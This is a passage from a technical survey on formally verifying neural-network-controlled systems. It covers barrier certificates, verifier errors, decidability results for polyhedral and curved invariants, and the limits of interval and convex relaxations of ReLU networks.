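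Another way is to reduce the number of linear pieces in a ReLU network. Yang and colleagues add a penalty when neighbouring states have different activation patterns. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and Qin, 2024) penalizes the number of regions at the boundary of the safe set, each of which an exact verifier has to examine. In its simulations, this penalty and a faster check made verification significantly more efficient without making the barrier functions worse. Yang and colleagues combined their penalty with other improvements and obtained verified functions for all nine cersyve tasks. These results support training with verification in mind, but only for systems with few state variables.

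For large groups of robots or vehicles, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, avoid training one function of all the state variables. Each agent i has its own function hᵢ, which depends on its own state and those of nearby agents and must stay at or above zero. The condition is

ḣᵢ ≥ μᵢᵢhᵢ + the sum of μᵢⱼhⱼ over the neighbours j, with μᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every j other than i.

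If every h is at least zero and hᵢ reaches zero, the remaining terms on the right are nonnegative, so hᵢ cannot fall below zero and the group stays safe. Zhou and colleagues train and verify the functions on a small group, then reuse them in larger groups made up of the same local structures.

### Certificates that people cannot read

None of these training methods makes the resulting invariant easier to understand. An engineer can recognize the braking distance in the cruise control invariant 2Bp > v² and might notice a missing term, but nobody can do this with thousands of weights. People therefore have to rely entirely on the verifier for the proof, and inspecting the network won't reveal an error in the model of the environment.

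Verifiers also make mistakes. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer and NeuralSAT gave 94, although both solved all of cersyve. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is to require tools to output a proof whenever they report that no counterexample exists.

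## What is proved about the limits of each form

Theorems about expressiveness and precision come from different fields. Researchers in program analysis study when an algorithm can decide whether an invariant of a given form exists, and researchers in neural network verification study which true statements about a network a verifier can prove from its bounds.

### A rotation without a polyhedral invariant

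Consider the system

(x′, y′) = (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y).

Each step rotates the plane by about 53 degrees and preserves distances from the origin, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. As with the earlier rotating system, a network with four ReLU neurons can compute the step exactly. If Init is the box |x|, |y| ≤ 0.4 and Safe is the box |x|, |y| ≤ 1, the disc of radius 1 is an inductive invariant.

The turn is an irrational fraction of a full circle, so no state except the origin ever returns to an earlier position. The proof follows a state that starts at (1, 0). After n steps it is at (a/5ⁿ, b/5ⁿ) for some integers a and b. After one step, a = 3 and b = 4. Each further step replaces a with 3a − 4b and b with 4a + 3b, which again leave the remainders 3 and 4 when divided by 5. So b is never 0 after the start, and the state cannot return to (1, 0).

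Now suppose that some bounded, finite union of polyhedra is inductive and contains a point other than the origin. We can assume that the polyhedra include their boundaries, since adding them keeps the union inductive. Let R be the largest distance from the origin to any point of the union, and start the system at a point at that distance. It visits infinitely many different points, all at distance R and all in the union. Each of them must be a corner of one of the polyhedra. Otherwise it would be the midpoint of a short segment inside a polyhedron, and one end of that segment would be farther away than R. But finitely many polyhedra have only finitely many corners, so no such union exists. (The visited points also come arbitrarily close to every point of the circle of radius R, so the union would have to contain the entire circle.)

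This rules out boxes, octagons and all other bounded polyhedra, as well as finite unions of them. It also rules out every ReLU barrier function, because a bounded level set of a ReLU network is a finite union of polyhedra. If each step also shrinks the state slightly, polygons work again, but they may need many sides. For a shrinking factor of 0.9999, the condition for regular polygons in the section on templates requires 223 sides.

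In *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation*, Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues (2019) give a similar rotation as an example. They also find that the only inductive unbounded union containing the starting point is the whole plane.

### Forms with a fixed number of parameters

An algorithm can decide whether an invariant exists if the form has a fixed number of parameters and the system involves only polynomials. *On the decidability of the existence of polyhedral invariants in transition systems* (Monniaux, 2017) proves this for polyhedra with at most k facets. *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems* (Monniaux, 2026) describes a more general version, in which the form may combine polynomial inequalities with "and" and "or". This version covers boxes, octagons, ellipsoids, polynomial level sets of a fixed degree, and unions of at most m boxes.

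The proof expresses the question as one formula about real numbers, which states that some parameter values give a set that contains Init, lies within Safe, and contains every successor of each of its states. An algorithm can decide any formula of this kind by eliminating the variables one at a time. For the boxes |x|, |y| ≤ r and the original rotating system, eliminating x and y leaves conditions on r alone. These include 1.131r ≤ r and r ≥ 0.4, which cannot both hold.

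The result also holds for ReLU networks in a polynomial environment, because polynomial conditions can describe each neuron exactly, as in the sum-of-squares method. But it is of little practical use, because the formula needs at least one variable per neuron and Monniaux notes that these elimination methods do not scale. For tanh or sigmoid networks, the formula would contain exponentials, which the algorithm cannot handle.

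### Polyhedra with any number of facets

A user could run this test for polyhedra with up to 3 facets, then 4, and so on, but if no polyhedron works, the search never ends. In 2017, Monniaux asked whether any algorithm could always give an answer. He proved that none can if programs may test a quadratic condition, but the question remained open for programs with only linear arithmetic. In *Completeness in static analysis by abstract interpretation, a personal point of view* (2022), he reported that his attempts to settle it had failed. In September 2026, he proved that no such algorithm exists, even for deterministic programs with six variables.

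The proof uses counter machines, very simple programs that add to, subtract from and test two whole-number counters. No algorithm can decide for every counter machine whether it eventually stops. Monniaux builds a larger program around the machine with four more variables, here called t, y, r and s. The variable t counts the machine's steps, and y is the sum 1 + 2 + … + t. After each machine step, the program copies t and y into r and s and then counts down:

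(r, s) → (r − 1, s − r) as long as r ≥ 1.

The machine may take its next step only when r and s are both 0. If r = 0 and s ≤ −1, the program enters an unsafe location, which never happens in a real run. After the fourth step, for example, the countdown goes from (4, 10) to (3, 6), (2, 3), (1, 1) and (0, 0).

Suppose the machine runs forever. The pairs (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 6) and so on lie on a parabola. Even if the proof uses a separate polyhedron for each program location, one of them must contain infinitely many of these points. That polyhedron also contains a ray along which r grows without limit. The parabola curves upwards, so the ray eventually drops below it. From a point below the parabola, such as (4, 9), the countdown ends at (0, −1), which is unsafe. Therefore, no polyhedral invariant can prove the program safe.

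If the machine stops, the program has only finitely many reachable states. A polyhedron containing them also contains their averages, from which the machine might take steps that never occur in a real run. But the average of two different points on the parabola lies above it. For example, the average of (1, 1) and (3, 6) is (2, 3.5), which counts down to (0, 0.5), where the machine cannot continue because s is 0.5, not 0. Monniaux uses this to construct a polyhedral invariant. Such an invariant therefore exists exactly when the machine stops, so an algorithm that could always decide whether one exists could also decide whether the machine stops.

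The theorem also covers systems controlled by a neural network whose environment switches between linear rules, as in the work of Bacci and colleagues, because the environment could run Monniaux's program regardless of the network's output. It does not directly cover a system in which one ReLU network computes the next state. Such a network is a continuous function, so it would also have to define what happens for r between 0 and 1, and those extra steps might break the invariant. The question is still open for linear programs with two to five variables.

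### Unions of polyhedra and curved sets

Fijalkow and colleagues study systems with one initial state and one unsafe state, where each step multiplies the state by any one of several fixed matrices. They prove that no algorithm can always decide whether such a system has a suitable invariant that is a finite union of polyhedra. If the polyhedra must include their boundaries, this holds even for systems with nine 3×3 matrices.

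The proof starts from a puzzle with nine pairs of words made of the digits 0 and 2. The player repeatedly chooses a pair and appends its first word to one line and its second word to another. No algorithm can decide for every such puzzle whether the player can continue forever without the lines disagreeing. The system's state records the difference between the two lines, read as numbers in base 4, and the place value of the next digit in each line. Choosing a pair multiplies the state by a matrix.

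If the player can continue forever, the states approach the unsafe state (0, 0, 0). The system never reaches this state, but any invariant that includes its own boundary must contain it. If the player cannot continue forever, every sequence of choices leads to a disagreement within some fixed number of digits, and later digits are too small to cancel that disagreement. The early states, together with a region where the difference is large enough, then form an inductive union of polyhedra.

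A system controlled by a neural network can have the same problem if its environment can choose between several linear rules. Allowing curved sets does not help, because Fijalkow and colleagues note that their proof also works for semialgebraic sets, which are defined by polynomial equations and inequalities of any degree, and for the larger o-minimal families. In an o-minimal family, every set on a line consists of finitely many points and intervals.

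With only one matrix, they do have an algorithm for unions that include their boundaries. It depends on the sizes of the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure how much the matrix stretches or shrinks the space:

- If an eigenvalue is larger than 1 in size, the state usually moves away in some direction. The first few states and everything sufficiently far out form an invariant.
- If one is smaller than 1, part of the state usually shrinks towards zero, and the first few states and a small set around zero are enough.
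- If all are exactly 1, the algorithm can in most cases compute the smallest inductive union and test whether it contains the unsafe state. For example, if a third variable z alternates between 1 and −1 while x and y rotate as above, the smallest union consists of the two planes z = 1 and z = −1.

For a ReLU network, the result can help near a fixed point, where Vincent and Schwager begin their search. It does not cover a loop that keeps moving between affine regions.

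Fijalkow and colleagues had earlier shown that, for one matrix, an algorithm can also decide whether a semialgebraic invariant exists. Curves make a difference for the irrational rotation, for example. When the rotation starts from (1, 0), the circle x² + y² = 1 is an invariant that excludes every unsafe point not on it. *O-Minimal Invariants for Linear Loops* (Almagor, Chistikov and colleagues, 2018) extended the work of Fijalkow and colleagues to o-minimal invariants and more kinds of unsafe sets. One of its two results depends on Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory about exponentials.

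| Form | System | Can an algorithm always decide whether an invariant exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of parameters | polynomial rules, ReLU networks | yes |
| Polyhedra with any number of facets | linear rules with conditions, 6 variables | no |
| Polyhedra with any number of facets | linear rules with conditions, 2 to 5 variables | open |
| Unions of polyhedra | several matrices | no |
| Unions of polyhedra with their boundaries | one matrix | yes |
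| Semialgebraic sets | several matrices | no |
| Semialgebraic sets | one matrix | yes |

### Networks that intervals bound almost exactly

Whether a verifier can prove a valid candidate depends partly on how the network computes its function. For the system with one variable and two neurons, x′ = ReLU(2x + 1) − 2 · ReLU(x), interval bounds could not prove the candidate −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 with any number of cuts. But another network computes the same function:

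x′ = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(2x + 1)).

On the candidate, the inner neuron's output is between 0 and 3, and the outer neuron's is between 0 and 1. The interval bounds on x′ are therefore 0 and 1, which is exact, and the proof needs no cuts. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that a network with exact interval bounds exists for every continuous, piecewise linear function of one variable that only rises or only falls.

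Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that, for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box in the region differ from the true minimum and maximum of f by at most δ.

The proof constructs the network by cutting the graph of f into horizontal slices of height at most δ/2. Each slice gets a subnetwork that outputs roughly 0 where f is below the slice and 1 where f is above it. The subnetwork adds up bumps, each equal to 1 on one block of a fine grid and 0 a short distance away, and then caps the sum at 1. On a given box, interval bounds are exact for every slice that f stays clearly above or below. At each end of the range, at most two slices add error, and each adds at most its height.

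Suppose a network computes the next state, and the candidate invariant is a box such that every successor of a state in the box lies inside it, at least δ from the boundary. By the theorem, some other network differs from this one by at most δ and has interval bounds that prove the box inductive in a single pass. However, the result applies to the new network, which may be enormous, and the paper gives no way to train one. The theorem also does not help when no box is inductive, as in the original rotating system.

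### Claims without a margin

The tolerance δ cannot be zero for every function. For example, 1 − |x| is positive on every box |x| ≤ a with a < 1. If a network computes it as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the interval lower bound on this box is 1 − 2a, so interval analysis can prove that the function is positive only for a < 0.5.

A better network might get closer to 1, but Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that none can succeed on every such box. Any continuous function with these signs is zero at both −1 and 1. They show, by going through the operations that make up a ReLU network, that if a network has the same output at several points, its interval bounds include that output on some slightly smaller box between them. So there is a box strictly between −1 and 1 on which the function is positive but the interval bounds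 include 0.

This is compatible with the positive theorem because, as a approaches 1, the smallest value of the function on the box approaches 0 and drops below any fixed δ. Intervals fail only on claims that hold by a very small margin.

Networks with a single hidden layer have a stricter limit. Suppose the output must alternate between 1 and −1 at points spaced 2 apart, and keep its sign within a distance α of each point. Mirman and colleagues prove that intervals cannot verify any one-layer network that does this for 2/α + 5 points (rounded up) or more. With α = 0.5, that is nine points. The limit comes from the intervals, since a one-layer network can classify any number of such points correctly. Mirman and colleagues also cite a result that networks with two hidden layers can approximate continuous functions in a way that intervals can verify.

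### The maximum of two inputs

Linear bounds keep more information than intervals, but they also have a limit once there are two inputs. The maximum of x and y needs only one ReLU neuron:

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

A network can compute the maximum of x and y as ReLU(x − y) + y. On the square 0 ≤ x, y ≤ 1, this maximum is at most 1, but interval bounds give an upper bound of 2. A linear bound gives 1.5. Since x − y lies between −1 and 1, the ReLU neuron outputs at most 0.5(x − y) + 0.5. Adding y gives the upper bound 0.5(x + y) + 0.5, which reaches 1.5 at the corner (1, 1).

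This is the best possible result for a single-neuron relaxation, which bounds each neuron's output using only that neuron's input. The triangle relaxation is the tightest of these. For a neuron with input z, it uses the same upper line and both lower lines, 0 and z.

Baader and colleagues proved in 2023 that every other ReLU network that computes the maximum of x and y has the same problem. Near a suitable point on the diagonal x = y, each neuron either never switches between active and inactive or switches exactly on the diagonal. They show that a network with a single neuron can replace the full network near that point without loosening the triangle bounds. This single-neuron network is the one above, up to a shift and a change of scale, so the full network's bounds are also too loose on some box.

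The check for monotone systems finds the true range easily, since it evaluates the maximum only at the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). A claim can therefore be easy to prove even when these relaxations fail to prove it.

### Looking at several neurons together

A multi-neuron relaxation can relate a neuron's output to other values in the layer. For the maximum, it can use x ≤ 1 to derive ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y. Adding y to both sides gives the exact upper bound 1.

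But Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that these relaxations also fail on some networks, with errors as large as we like. Their example has one input x between −1 and 1. The first layer computes p = ReLU(x + 1) and q = ReLU(x), and the rest of the network computes

2T · (|p − 1| + |q − 0.5|)

for some positive number T. As x goes from −1 to 1, the point (p, q) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). On this bent path, the output is never less than T. A convex set that contains (0, 0) and (2, 1) must also contain their midpoint (1, 0.5), where the output is 0. A relaxation that works one layer at a time passes such a convex set to the next layer, so its lower bound is at most 0, however large T is.

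Relating several layers at once does not solve the problem in general. Mao and colleagues separate the two parts of the network with layers that pass their input through unchanged, adding these layers until no constraint spans both parts. A relaxation that handles 99% of a network's layers together is still inexact on some network, and only one that treats the entire network as a single unit is always exact. The result also holds for sigmoid and tanh networks. In the newest version of the paper, they formalized all their theorems and proofs in the proof-checking language Lean.

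Multi-neuron relaxations still have an advantage over single-neuron ones. For every ReLU network on a bounded polyhedron, there is another network with the same outputs for which the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact bounds. This second network is the original followed by a few neurons that clip the output to its true range, so building it requires already knowing that range. If the range used is too small, the new network computes a different function, and a proof about it does not establish anything about the original.

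### What splitting changes

These negative results apply to bounds on the whole input region at once. Mao and colleagues prove that the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation becomes exact if we divide the region into polyhedra that remain convex after every layer. A ReLU network on a bounded polyhedron always has such a division, because it has finitely many affine regions. In the example with T, a single cut at x = 0 makes the path of (p, q) straight on each half, and even the triangle relaxation then gives the lower bound T.

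The upper bound on the maximum depends on how we cut the square. If we cut along x = y, the network is affine on each piece and the bound is exactly 1. If we cut into smaller squares of side w instead, the bound on the square at the corner (1, 1) is 1 + w/2, which approaches 1 as w shrinks but never reaches it. Box splitting therefore cannot prove a candidate that requires max(x, y) ≤ 1, but it can succeed if the candidate leaves some slack. For example, suppose x′ = 0.8 · max(x, y) and the candidate requires x′ ≤ 1. The bound on x′ over the whole square is 1.2, which is too large, but cutting the square into four equal squares reduces it to 1.

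Splitting on neurons can require exponentially many pieces. Mao and colleagues extend the network to compute the maximum of d inputs by comparing one more input at a time. With single-neuron relaxations, a program that splits on neurons needs 2ᵈ⁻¹ pieces to get exact bounds for this network, or 524,288 for 20 inputs. With the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation, it needs only one. They also prove that, in the worst case, this relaxation never needs more pieces than single-neuron ones, though each piece takes much more computation. Computing exact bounds is coNP-hard, so no method can be fast on all networks unless P = NP.

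No amount of splitting proves the disc inductive under the irrational rotation, because states on its edge stay on the edge. A sum-of-squares certificate like the one for the original rotating system needs no such margin. With z₁ = 0.6x − 0.8y and z₂ = 0.8x + 0.6y as the new neuron inputs, and the outputs w₁, …, w₄ and differences d₁ = w₁ − w₂ and d₂ = w₃ − w₄ as before, it is

x² + y² − x′² − y′² = (z₁ − d₁)² + (z₂ − d₂)² + 4(w₁w₂ + w₃w₄).

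Every term on the right is at least zero, so the distance from the origin never increases.
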